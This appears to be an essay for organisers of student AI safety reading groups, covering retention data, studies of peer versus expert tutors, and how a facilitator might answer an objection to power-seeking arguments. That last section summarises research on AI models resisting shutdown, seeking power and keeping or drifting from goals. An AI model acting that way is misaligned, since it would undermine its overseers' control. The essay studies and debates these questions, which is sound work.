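Almost all the facilitators in the autumn 2022 programme at Harvard and MIT had done research, but their expertise was not enough to keep most participants coming. About 130 people joined the programme's 13 introductory groups, and only about 60 were still attending as the term ended. That is 46%, compared with the 60% implied by the attrition rate in the organisers' teaching guide. If 46% is typical, a programme with groups of eight would need 27% of its finishers to return as facilitators, rather than 21%.

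Attrition was much higher at MIT than at Harvard, although both used facilitators with research experience. The organisers suspected that this was partly because MIT's programme started later, had no office, and had fewer friends joining together. They also found that participants' favourite material, on how researchers study the inner workings of AI models, came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. Even an excellent facilitator could have done little about most of these problems. But nobody knows how many people would have stayed if the facilitators had been near-peers, so experts may still have helped retention.

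The subject may also affect retention. The same organisers ran two AI governance groups that kept 14 of their 15 participants. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that the initiative's technical groups ended the year at about 50% of their starting size and its policy groups at about 85%. Technical readings may put more people off, or people who choose policy may be more committed. The policy programmes were also much smaller.

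Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative found that its best discussions had five or six people, so it now recommends starting technical groups with 10 to 12 participants and policy groups with six to eight. Larger starting groups also reduce the number of facilitators a programme needs. If half the participants finish, 18% of finishers would have to return as facilitators with groups of 11, compared with 25% with groups of eight. But the first few meetings will be crowded, and a near-peer facilitator may find 12 people difficult to manage.

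### Comparing completion rates

Completion rates don't reliably show which programme has the best facilitators, because organisers count different people and define completion differently. AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 round had 118 applicants, of whom 63 attended at least one meeting and 30 completed the course. That is 48% of those who attended, but 25% of applicants. In summer 2024, the organisers accepted 82 people, of whom 60 attended and 38 completed the course, which is 63% of those who attended, but 46% of those accepted. Completion among those who attended therefore rose from 48% to 63%, but an organiser who compared the winter rate for attendees with the summer rate for accepted applicants would see almost no change.

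Completion rates can also differ from final-week attendance. In that summer round, 63% of the people who came at least once completed the course, but attendance in the final week was only about 48%. Jones gave two different figures for the March 2024 course, first reporting that 74% of participants attended the last learning session, then giving 71% when comparing it with the June course.

| Programme | People counted at the start | What counts as staying | Rate |
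|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, summer 2021 | Everyone accepted | Attended at least three quarters of discussions | 71% |
| Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | Everyone enrolled | Still attending as the term ended | 46% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | People who attended at least once | Completed | 48% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | People who attended at least once | Completed | 63% |
| BlueDot, March 2024 | Participants on the course | Attended the last learning session | 74% or 71% |
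| BlueDot, June 2024 | Participants on the course | Attended session 8 | 67% |
| Georgia Tech technical groups, 2025–26 | Starting group size | Final group size | 50% |
| Georgia Tech policy groups, 2025–26 | Starting group size | Final group size | 85% |

Longer programmes lose more people even if each meeting is just as good. If 8% of the remaining participants leave after every meeting, 78% of those who started a four-week course will attend its last meeting, compared with 56% for an eight-week course. Jones thought an extra week might explain why attendance fell slightly between BlueDot's March and June courses.

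Admissions also affect retention. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary of opinions from organisers of 13 student alignment groups, organisers agreed that an application taking at least 15 minutes helps screen out people who are likely to leave. They also thought that food, printed readings and smooth organisation helped keep people. A programme that does all this may keep more people than one that accepts almost everyone, as AIS Collab Germany did in summer 2024, even if its facilitators are no better.

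Jones compared BlueDot's attendance with completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses. But anyone can sign up for most of those courses out of curiosity, while BlueDot's participants had applied, been accepted and joined a small group that expected them every week. His comparison with BlueDot's own alignment course a year earlier, when an estimated 44% attended the last learning session, is more useful, but BlueDot had changed too much between the two courses for anyone to credit the facilitators with the improvement.

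### High ratings from the people who stayed

Recent programmes report even higher satisfaction than EA Cambridge did in 2021. The Better Futures Fellowship page gives an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of ten across 11 rounds of AI safety courses. AI Safety Collab's notice for its summer 2025 round gave a completion rate of 63% and satisfaction of 8.9 for earlier rounds. Its winter 2026 notice, by Lili and Dennis, gave 54% and 9.5. Satisfaction apparently rose while completion fell, but neither notice explains how the organisers calculated these figures.

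The course may have improved for those who stayed. But satisfaction can also rise because unhappy people leave before the final survey.

A final survey misses people who left early, even if everyone who finishes answers it. At TARA, a technical AI safety training programme, all 19 people who completed the course filled in the final survey and rated the course 9.43 on average, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. TARA's weekly surveys, which about 90% of people completed on average, are a better model for student groups because they can record the views of people who later drop out.

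Organisers can also ask people why they left. BlueDot Impact invited its dropouts to an interview around the tenth week, when some had probably been gone for a month or more. A student organiser could instead send a short message after someone misses two meetings in a row, asking whether the problem was the time, the readings or the discussion. The message should come from the organiser, because few people will tell a facilitator that he was the reason they stopped coming.

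## What controlled studies of student and expert tutors found

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned alignment participants to near-peer or expert facilitators and then tested what they learned. Universities have made similar comparisons in medicine, health sciences and law. Student tutors in these studies usually did as well as staff or slightly worse, but most were further ahead of their learners than a near-peer alignment facilitator is.

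Some of the best comparisons come from problem-based learning, the tutored case discussions common in medical schools. A group might discuss why a woman has waves of pain running from her back to her leg, then read separately about what they could not explain and meet again to compare findings.

The tutor's job is close to an alignment facilitator's. *Peer versus staff tutoring in problem-based learning* (Schmidt, van der Arend and colleagues, 1995) describes the tutor as someone who stimulates discussion, supplies information when the group needs it, checks progress and notices who is contributing. Tutors are not supposed to lecture, and they cannot fully prepare because what they need to say depends on where the group gets stuck.

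### Test scores at Maastricht

The largest comparison covered 1,800 health sciences students at the University of Limburg in Maastricht, the Netherlands, in 1989–90. The university randomly assigned students and tutors to new groups for every six-week course. Staff led 334 groups and students led 400. Each course ended with a test marked from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark, and tutors took no part in the marking.

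| Year of study | Average mark with a student tutor | Average mark with a staff tutor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.56 | 6.62 | 0.06 |
| Second | 6.65 | 6.86 | 0.21 |
| Third | 6.69 | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 6.66 | 6.69 | 0.03 |
| All years | 6.64 | 6.79 | 0.15 |

The overall gap was probably not due to chance, but it was small. It equals about 0.23 standard deviations of the groups' average marks, and it would be smaller relative to individual marks, which vary more. If individual marks had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as they did in a law exam at the same university, having a staff tutor raised a student's mark by about 0.09 standard deviations.

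The gap almost disappeared in the first year. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that beginners prefer tutors who understand how they think and speak their language. That would be good news for introductory fellowships, but the differences between the gaps in the four years were not statistically significant. The students' ratings of their tutors give the idea more support. First-years rated student tutors higher than staff on using their knowledge, contributing relevant points and asking stimulating questions, while students in later years rated staff higher on all three.

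A smaller study in the law faculty found a much larger gap. *Peer teaching and higher level cognitive learning outcomes in problem-based learning* (Moust, De Volder and Nuy, 1989) used an essay test to assess reasoning as well as recall in 205 first-years. One question asked what the council could do about a bar owner whose outdoor tables covered 84 square metres when his licence allowed 80, and how he could defend himself against each measure. Students with staff tutors averaged 6.1, about 0.44 standard deviations higher than those with student tutors, whose average of 5.4 was below the pass mark.

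This is the most worrying result for student alignment groups, because discussing an alignment reading also involves making an argument and anticipating the replies. But it is less certain than it looks, because Moust and colleagues did not report assigning students at random, and they analysed students who worked in groups of about ten as if each had learned alone. If 13% of the variation in marks came from differences between groups, as Zhang and colleagues found in their trial of medical tutors, the margin of error would be about one and a half times as large, and the gap would be on the border of statistical significance.

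Moust and Schmidt (1994), in *Effects of staff and student tutors on student achievement*, also used essay questions at the law school, but found that 200 students with student tutors did as well as 207 with staff tutors. They assessed each answer as a whole, then broke a sample of the answers into separate statements for a closer comparison.

The two kinds of tutor may still have differed in quality. Under the same assumption about groups, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations. If students with student tutors had done a quarter of a standard deviation worse, the study would more likely than not have missed the difference.

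### Reviews of many courses

*Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning* (Leary, Walker and colleagues, 2013) combined 223 results from 94 studies that compared problem-based learning with lectures or other traditional teaching. On average, problem-based learning had an advantage of 0.24 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.25 with novice tutors, and it was not detectably different with expert tutors or when a course used both.

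Leary and colleagues, however, defined experts loosely, as tutors who held at least one more degree than their learners. By that standard, a doctoral student in biology would be an expert facilitator for undergraduates discussing alignment, while a fourth-year undergraduate who had spent two years on alignment research would be a novice. The studies also compared each kind of tutor with lectures, so the courses with novice tutors may have had easier material. For 60 of the 223 results, Leary and colleagues had too little information about the tutors to classify them.

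They also found that students learned less when their tutors had led such groups for more years, but only where problem-based learning extended beyond a single class. One possible reason is that the tutors were tired. The finding gives little reason to turn away a facilitator who wants to return for a second term.

Some programmes might pair a near-peer facilitator with a researcher. *Expert Versus Novice Tutors*, an earlier meta-analysis, found that a mixture of peers and instructors did best, but Leary and colleagues found no such advantage. In *The Impact of Tutor Expertise*, Mlika, Majdi Zorgati and Mezni found a difference in favour of non-experts, but they considered their results inconclusive and called for an agreed definition of expertise.

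More recent reviews cover many other kinds of teaching by fellow students. *Effectiveness of Peer-assisted learning in medical education* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2025) pooled 81 randomised trials with 6,752 participants. In the 31 trials that tested theoretical knowledge, students who learned from peers scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than those who had traditional teaching.

An organiser should not expect a similar gain from replacing an expert with a student. Results varied between trials far more than chance would produce, and many trials did not test that replacement. Some compared a student teacher with a video, and in others students worked in pairs or study groups without a designated tutor. The average difference was close to zero in the trials on ultrasound, on surgical skills, and on taking histories and examining patients. Li and colleagues suggested that peer tutors may know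 too little about specialised subjects to explain them in depth or offer several perspectives.

Peer teaching may also suit practical skills better than theory. *Effectiveness of peer teaching in health professions education*, a review of 44 randomised trials, found that peer teaching was better than conventional teaching for practical procedures but about equal for theoretical knowledge. Elmi-Terander (2026), in *Peer Learning in Medical and Health Professions Education*, describes another meta-analysis with a similar pattern and recommends that faculty help moderate sessions so that they cover the theory. A coding course like UBC's somewhat resembles practical training, but most alignment discussions are closer to theory.

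Students taught by near-peers sometimes do better on written tests. In *Leveraging near-peer teaching*, medical students attended a workshop on treating opioid overdoses with the drug naloxone. Those with near-peer teachers answered 84.5% of a knowledge test correctly, and those with faculty 80.2%. However, only 288 of the 537 students who attended provided complete data, and the near-peers' students did slightly worse on the questions about using naloxone (77.9% against 80.4%).

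### How student tutors may make up for knowing less

Student tutors often do not do clearly worse than staff, even though they know less about the subject. Schmidt and Moust (1995), in *What makes a tutor effective?*, tested a possible explanation using data from 524 tutorial groups and their 261 tutors. The explanation depends on two qualities. Cognitive congruence is a tutor's ability to explain things in terms that learners already understand. Social congruence is an informal, empathetic closeness to learners that makes it easy for them to admit confusion.

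*Cognitive and social congruence in peer-assisted learning*, a review of later research, describes a model in which knowing the subject and being close to the learners both make a tutor more cognitively congruent. The group then functions better, and its members become more interested, study more on their own and get better marks.

For example, a participant might not see why developers train a reward model instead of asking people to rate every answer. She would be embarrassed to ask a researcher, but she asks a student who was confused by the same thing in the autumn. The student explains that training requires far more ratings than people could provide, so the reward model learns to predict the ratings they would have given. The participant can follow this because it uses only ideas from the reading. Someone else then asks what happens when the predictions are wrong, and perhaps both of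 them read more about it that week.

If the two influences simply add up, the first part of the model is roughly

C = a × E + b × S,

where C is cognitive congruence, E is the tutor's use of subject knowledge, S is social congruence, and a and b measure how much each one matters. A near-peer whose E is lower than an expert's by ΔE can explain things just as well if their S is higher by ΔS and

b × ΔS = a × ΔE.

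Moust and Schmidt (1995) proposed in *Facilitating small-group learning* that this kind of compensation explains why so many comparisons of student and staff tutors find no difference. Their examples include two law-school experiments, with 230 and 160 students, in which Moust randomly assigned first-years to student or staff tutors. The students probably overlap with those in the 1994 article, so these experiments add little to the evidence on marks.

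Moust and Schmidt then looked at what the tutors did. In two first-year law courses with 202 and 150 students, they asked students to rate their tutors from 1 to 5 on 39 statements, such as whether the tutor used the same terminology as the students or belittled them when they were wrong.

| What students rated | First course: student tutors | First course: staff | Second course: student tutors | Second course: staff |
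|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of expertise | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Cognitive congruence | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Social congruence | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| References to the exam | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Authoritarian behaviour | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Attention to cooperation | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The ratings fit the theory well. Student tutors scored higher on both kinds of congruence in both courses, and staff used their expertise more in the second. One student said in an interview that her student tutor could usually name the group's difficulty in a word, while other tutors took some time to see it.

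But the first course had only 13 tutors and the second had nine, so a few unusually friendly students or distant lecturers could account for much of the difference. Students also knew which tutors were staff, and someone who likes a tutor may rate everything about that tutor generously. Understanding tutors may improve discussions, but a lively discussion may also make a tutor seem more understanding than they are.

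Researchers have also had trouble measuring the two kinds of congruence separately. The questionnaire study *A novel instrument of cognitive and social congruence within peer-assisted learning* found that informal conversation and a non-judgemental atmosphere were associated with cognitive congruence, and explaining topics in students' own language with social congruence, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the interviews for *Qualitative analysis of cognitive and social congruence in peer-assisted learning*, trust in the tutor was part of both, and cognitive congruence included the student tutor's own expertise.

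*Observational analysis of near-peer and faculty tutoring in problem-based learning groups* points out that most theories of how tutors succeed rest on what people remember in surveys and interviews, so direct observation would help. Organisers can still look for facilitators who explain a reading in plain words and don't make people feel stupid, without settling which kind of congruence each habit belongs to.

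### When expertise matters more

Friendliness can't fully make up for a lack of subject knowledge, because facilitators can't explain a method they haven't understood. *Influence of tutors' subject-matter expertise on student effort and achievement* (Schmidt, van der Arend, Moust and colleagues, 1993) compared expert and non-expert staff tutors across 336 health sciences groups at Maastricht. The experts' students spent more time studying on their own and got somewhat better marks.

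The tutors' skill at running discussions also affected marks, and tutors who used their knowledge more tended to have more of this skill. The researchers concluded that a tutor needs both knowledge and skill. This is stricter than the formula above, in which plenty of one quality can make up for a lack of another. But a correlation between knowledge and skill cannot show that both are necessary. Testing that would require comparing tutors who were strong in one and weak in the other.

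The benefit of expertise was greatest in the first year. This is compatible with the later finding that student tutors did almost as well as staff with first-years, because a student tutor differs from a non-expert lecturer. A third-year who leads a first-year course has usually taken it and remembers which parts were hard, while a lecturer from another department may know the material less well and have no such memory. Moust and Schmidt noted that the law school's staff tutors included people who were not lawyers, such as a sociologist of law. When Moust removed the non-experts from his analysis, expertise did make a difference to marks. He removed them after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

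In an alignment programme, a machine learning engineer leading a session on tort law is probably closer to the lecturer from another department than to an expert. A near-peer who studied that week's readings last term may be a better choice.

The most useful finding for organisers comes from *Resolving inconsistencies in tutor expertise research* (Schmidt, 1994), which used records from 1,800 Maastricht students. The tutor's expertise mattered mainly when a course unit was poorly structured or when students reported that they lacked prior knowledge. Schmidt attributed this to learners needing some way to tell what is relevant. They can get it from what they already know or from the course materials. If either falls short, they turn to the tutor, who is much less help without a good knowledge of the subject.

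Newcomers to alignment often lack the prior knowledge, and organisers can't do much about that before the first meeting, but they can improve the materials. If the session plan is only to discuss a paper on debate between AI systems, the facilitator has to decide which of its claims matter. The plan's writer can make that decision in advance by having participants explain why a false answer should lose and then improve the method. A good plan should therefore help a near-peer more than it helps an expert.

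Facilitators may still leave out the parts they find difficult. *Peer teachers as ultrasound instructors?* reviewed six direct comparisons with faculty, and peer teachers did equally well in five and better in one. In one study, though, experts seemed better at teaching the basic principles and physics of ultrasound. The peer teachers had skipped the theoretical introduction to leave more time for scanning. A near-peer facilitator could easily rush the technical half of a reading to reach the argument about its implications, so the plan should give the technical half its own question and ten minutes.

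Organisers with access to one or two researchers could send them to the meetings where knowledge is likely to matter most. Elmi-Terander proposes a similar arrangement for a neurosurgery research group, in which students would run the weekly meetings and senior colleagues would attend in rotation to make sure the group covers the theory.

### How far the findings apply to alignment

The student tutors in these studies were usually better prepared than near-peer alignment facilitators. In the 1989 law study, third- and fourth-years taught first-years. The faculty chose ten of the 15 volunteers and gave them the same two-day training as staff. The chosen students also practised on an earlier course with advice from an experienced tutor. High-achieving medical students seem to be drawn to teaching, according to *Learning Outputs for Peer Teachers in Undergraduate Medical Education*, so even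 unselected medical student volunteers may be unusually able.

An alignment facilitator who finished an eight-week fellowship in December may have spent only 16 hours in meetings. If tutors two or three years ahead of their students did as well as staff, it doesn't follow that a facilitator one term ahead will too. That facilitator may remember being confused more vividly, but will also still be confused about some of the same things.

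Student tutors also knew the exam, an advantage that near-peer facilitators don't have in an alignment programme because there is no exam. Law students told Moust and Schmidt in interviews that their student tutors pointed out which concepts would earn marks and how to phrase an answer. These tips were among the most specific things students said they valued, and they could raise test scores without improving anyone's understanding.

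Hari, Oppliger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Practical Skills Teaching by Near-Peers and Faculty*, found a similar focus on exams when they held discussions with 26 medical students and 22 near-peer teachers in Bern, Switzerland. Students felt safer asking near-peers questions. One said that with faculty they had to be almost 150% sure of an answer before speaking. But faculty were better at getting students to think about a question nobody had answered yet, while near-peers tended to fill the silence. One student said, "if you don't answer within three seconds, they'll come up with an explanation".

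A quick explanation does limited harm in a class on taking blood, where the near-peer is usually right and a doctor or an exam will probably correct any mistake. But many alignment questions have no agreed answer, and participants may never hear a second opinion. *Informal Near-Peer Teaching Effects on Medical Student Pre-Clinical Learning* reports that even in medicine, critics worry that near-peers have gaps in their knowledge and that nobody checks what they teach. Both problems are probably worse in a student club.

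Alignment readings also go out of date faster than anatomy does. A medical student can teach anatomy from two-year-old notes, but the organisers of an alignment course may have replaced half the papers since last term. This also affects researchers who have not kept up with topics outside their own. Reading the current texts will help both groups, but having to learn new material reduces the advantage of having recently taken the course.

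Finally, the Maastricht students met twice a week and spent much of their remaining time studying alone. Good tutors influenced learning partly through this private study. In a programme with no work between meetings, such as MAIA's in autumn 2026, a facilitator can't improve learning this way unless participants choose to read more. But participants who don't study alone also depend more on the meetings, so a confusing explanation could do more harm.

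The table gives the predictions that seem to follow for a near-peer facilitator who is one term ahead of the group.

| Finding in other subjects | Likely to apply to alignment? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Learners feel safer asking student tutors questions | Yes | Participants admit confusion more often than they would to a researcher |
| Student tutors explain things in learners' terms | Yes, if the facilitator understands the topic | Participants understand basic ideas, such as what a reward model does, about as well as an expert's group |
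| Students of both kinds of tutor get similar marks | Only partly | Participants can summarise a reading equally well but are worse at defending or criticising its argument |
| Expertise matters more when a course is poorly structured | Yes | The near-peer's group falls furthest behind in weeks with a vague session plan |
| Better tutors lead students to study more | Only where there is reading between meetings | In programmes without homework, differences between facilitators show up mainly in the discussion itself |

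A consortium such as AI Safety Collab could test the third prediction by randomly assigning participants to near-peers and experts who use the same session plans. By the sample-size formula used for the training trial, it would need about 58 groups, with four people tested in each, to detect a gap as large as the one in the 1989 law essays. It could reach that number in two rounds if it found 29 expert facilitators. Detecting a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would take more than 1,300 groups, but few organisers would need to know about it, because a gap that small would hardly justify delaying a group for a term to find an expert.

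## What happens when a facilitator cannot answer a hard objection

When a participant raises a serious objection to an argument in the readings and the facilitator cannot answer it, the safest response is probably to say so, keep the objection under consideration for the rest of the meeting and bring back an answer the following week. Nobody seems to have compared responses in alignment groups, so the evidence comes from experiments on persuasion and trust, and from people who disliked how effective altruism groups handled their questions.

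Suppose a group has just read the argument that advanced AI would seek power because money, computing power and freedom from being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Maya, a participant, says that the argument assumes a system with stable goals, which a trained language model may not have. Her facilitator, Leo, finished the course last term. He has never heard this objection and suspects she may be right.

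### The objection at full strength

Power is useful only to something that has aims. A language model could learn to predict text and write responses that score highly in training without wanting anything after a conversation ends. It will play a cautious nurse or a ruthless banker, depending on the prompt, and neither character has to last beyond the conversation.

Philosophers have raised the same doubt. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises the power-seeking argument on other grounds, but notes that many versions assume AI agents have goals and optimise for them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that this assumption may not be obvious.

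Recent experiments also support Maya. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, with one outcome in each pair written in seven versions, from worst to best. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also found that models' preferences between countries change with the deployment context.

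Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. Hägele and colleagues called variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". They found that the errors of the 2025 models they tested became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. A model without a settled view on being switched off seems unlikely to resist it.

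Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested a small model at 16 stages of its training, using 76 tasks designed to bring out reasoning such as how to avoid shutdown. The share of responses containing this reasoning rose from 25% to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12%. This rise and fall would be odd if the model had a settled desire for power. But Alparslan and colleagues warn that outputs alone do not establish a model's goals, so the low final figure can't show that the model has no desire for power.

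### The best reply

Leo could reply that Maya assumes an AI needs one permanent goal to seek power, when it only needs a goal that lasts long enough for it to make a plan and carry it out. The goal could come from a user. An agent told to maximise a fund's profits has a reason to gather resources and avoid interruption until the job is done, even if it has no goal the next day.

Some evidence suggests that current agents can hold a goal for that long. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation, then pressured them to pursue something else. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal. The researchers also point out that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily now limits the risk of deception and manipulation, so making agents steadier would remove a safeguard.

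AI companies are trying hard to make assistants better at keeping track of their tasks, because an assistant that loses track halfway through is not much use. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this point in reply to Hägele and colleagues, who argued that few possible systems behave like optimisers. Few possible systems write grammatical English either, but developers deliberately train models to do it.

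The same critique includes an objection to the paper's measure of incoherence. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 999 times in 1,000 and fails randomly once. Almost all of its error is variance, so it scores close to the maximum for incoherence, even though it nearly always completes the task. The paper's authors appear to have replied in a comment, accepting that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure.

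### What remains disputed

None of this shows that future models will have lasting goals of their own. The trading agents followed a goal somebody had given them, and they often abandoned it after seeing a record of weaker agents drifting away from it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that its results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. This weakens the evidence for Maya's side but doesn't support the other side.

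Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models will be more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made models' preferences more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer. These findings are compatible because Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mainly compared shorter and longer stretches of reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, most became slightly more consistent. Neither team found that larger models were reliably more coherent.

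Even a model with stable goals might not try to take over. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power-seeking arguments therefore have to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little unless we know an agent's goals. Instrumental convergence is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

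An unstable system could still be dangerous. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents, and they still worry about developers training models towards badly chosen goals. Maya's objection, if correct, would weaken one argument for expecting catastrophe without showing that AI is safe.

A good short answer would be that the argument requires a goal that lasts as long as a plan, that current agents can sometimes keep a goal for that long, and that nobody knows whether future models will have lasting goals of their own. Few near-peer facilitators could work this out while seven people watch. Leo has four realistic options.

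### Bluffing

Leo might say that anything intelligent must have goals, because intelligence means being good at achieving them. This doesn't answer Maya's objection, because it builds the assumption she disputes into the definition of intelligence. She will probably notice, since she has just been thinking about this point.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested how people respond to weak arguments in *Issue Involvement Can Increase or Decrease Persuasion* (1979). Students heard either strong or weak arguments for requiring undergraduates to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some were told that their own university would introduce the exam, which gave them a reason to care, and others that a different university would. Strong arguments were more persuasive when the exam would be at the students' own university, and weak arguments were less persuasive.

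Petty and Cacioppo proposed that involved people think harder about what they hear and are then persuaded largely by their own thoughts. An argument that mainly makes someone think of objections can leave them further from its conclusion than they were before. But the researchers had deliberately chosen weak arguments that provoked objections. A facilitator's improvised answer may not be as weak as those, and participants who were not following the discussion may accept it.

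A bad answer might also make Maya harder to persuade later. In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied something similar with beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. They gave some students arguments for a belief and showed others arguments against it along with refutations. In a later session, the students read a strong attack on the belief. Average agreement on a 15-point scale was about 12.6 with no attack and 6.6 after an attack without preparation. After an attack, it was 7.4 for students given supporting arguments and 10.3 for those who had seen objections refuted.

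McGuire compared this to inoculation, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. If Maya easily refutes Leo's argument, she may be more willing to dismiss a better version when she hears it from a researcher. This is an inference from McGuire's work, in which students defended beliefs they already held, whereas Maya is undecided about a claim she has just heard. I know of no experiment that tests whether a badly defended alignment argument has this effect.

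Bluffing can also make people trust the facilitator less. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. Confident witnesses were more believable at first. But after learning that the witnesses had made a mistake, people put more trust in one who had been unsure about the mistaken detail than in one who had been certain of everything. If a participant looks up the question at home and finds that the facilitator's answer was wrong, the facilitator may lose credibility even on topics they understand.

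James, an experienced organiser at the Global Challenges Project, which runs outreach to students, recalls making a similar mistake when he was new to effective altruism. He wrote that its conclusions seemed obvious to him then, and that when people disagreed he would "argue back in an unconvincing way" and made little progress. This is his own recollection, and he may have persuaded few people for other reasons. But a student who finished the course a term ago and now finds its conclusions obvious could easily do the same.

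### Citing authority

Leo could instead mention that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three eminent AI researchers, are worried about catastrophic risks. That would give Maya a reason not to dismiss the subject, but she still wouldn't know whether the power-seeking argument needs stable goals, or why these researchers think AI might have them.

Authority is also least likely to persuade the people who raise objections. In a later version of the exam experiment, reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman varied the source of the arguments as well as their strength. They told some students that the arguments came from an expert commission and others that they came from a high school class. Students who would not have to take the exam were influenced mainly by the source, while those who would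 were influenced mainly by the quality of the arguments. An appeal to famous names may therefore satisfy the quieter members of the group but do little to persuade Maya.

If a facilitator answers a hard objection by appealing to other people's confidence, participants who accept the appeal may regret it once they read the other side. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* describes an effective altruism retreat where nearly everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause. Its author knew not to change their mind too much after each conversation, but by the end "couldn't help but be convinced". Several months later, after rereading criticisms of the movement, they felt "duped". This happened at a retreat, not in a weekly discussion, and one person's experience cannot show how common it is.

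Leo can make better use of experts by citing them for a specific argument. Saying "Experts have thought about this" is much less helpful, because Maya cannot check it. He could instead say that Thorstad has written about what the power-seeking argument assumes, and offer to bring the two relevant pages next week. He should also be able to name a critic, since researchers disagree about this objection.

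### Handing the question to the group

Asking what everyone else thinks is often good facilitation. It gives Leo time to think and keeps the discussion from becoming a test of his knowledge. Someone else may also know the answer, particularly if the group includes a doctoral student.

A group can sometimes make progress even when nobody in it knows the answer. In *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (2009), Smith and colleagues gave genetics students a multiple-choice question, let them discuss it with their neighbours, and then tested them individually on a new question about the same idea. Students did better after the discussion, apparently even in groups where nobody had known the right answer at first. But these questions had one correct answer and the students had been taught the material they needed, whereas Maya's objection depends partly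 on papers that nobody in her group has read.

The group may not be able to answer the objection either. In BlueDot Impact's interviews, participants sometimes felt that the others in their group did not know the answer. A group can also settle on a wrong answer that one member states confidently, and Leo will not know enough to correct it. If he hands every difficult question to the group, participants will start to notice that he does it whenever he is stuck.

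Leo can improve the discussion by asking a smaller question. "Do language models have goals?" is too large for ten minutes, but he could ask pairs what they would expect to see if a model had a stable goal and what they would expect if it did not. One pair might suggest asking the model the same question in different settings, which is close to what researchers have done. Another might suggest giving it a long task and trying to distract it. Participants would then understand what kind of evidence bears on the objection, even though they could not settle it.

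He could also ask the group which step of the power-seeking argument fails if Maya is right. They can work this out from the reading alone. Someone may notice that the argument would still apply to an agent whose user gives it a goal, which is a large part of the best reply.

### Admitting ignorance and returning to the question

Leo may worry that participants will stop respecting him if he admits that he does not know. This worry has some basis. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 experiments in which people received advice about uncertain events, such as sports results. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who expressed uncertainty by giving a probability or saying that one outcome was more likely than another.

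Leo would therefore do better to say which part he does not know. He might say he is about 70% confident that the argument requires only a goal that lasts as long as a plan, but has no idea whether current models have such goals. This takes 15 seconds and gives Maya something to respond to.

Experts may find it easier to admit uncertainty than near-peers do. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (2010), Karmarkar and Tormala showed people restaurant reviews. Experts' reviews were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain, and non-experts' reviews when they sounded sure. A student facilitator who wants to win people over has some incentive to bluff. But the readers did not meet the reviewer again the following week or discover that he had been wrong, as a group might with its facilitator. A facilitator's job is also to help people think about the argument, whether or not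 they accept it.

After admitting that they cannot answer an objection, a facilitator still needs to come back to it. Hawking (2022), in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, describes a friend who joined an introductory fellowship on effective altruism and offered criticism when the organisers invited it in the first session. They were grateful but gave him no satisfying reply, then built on the claims he had questioned without ever returning to them. The friend later used "too EA" to describe things that appear to invite a free choice while steering people towards one answer.

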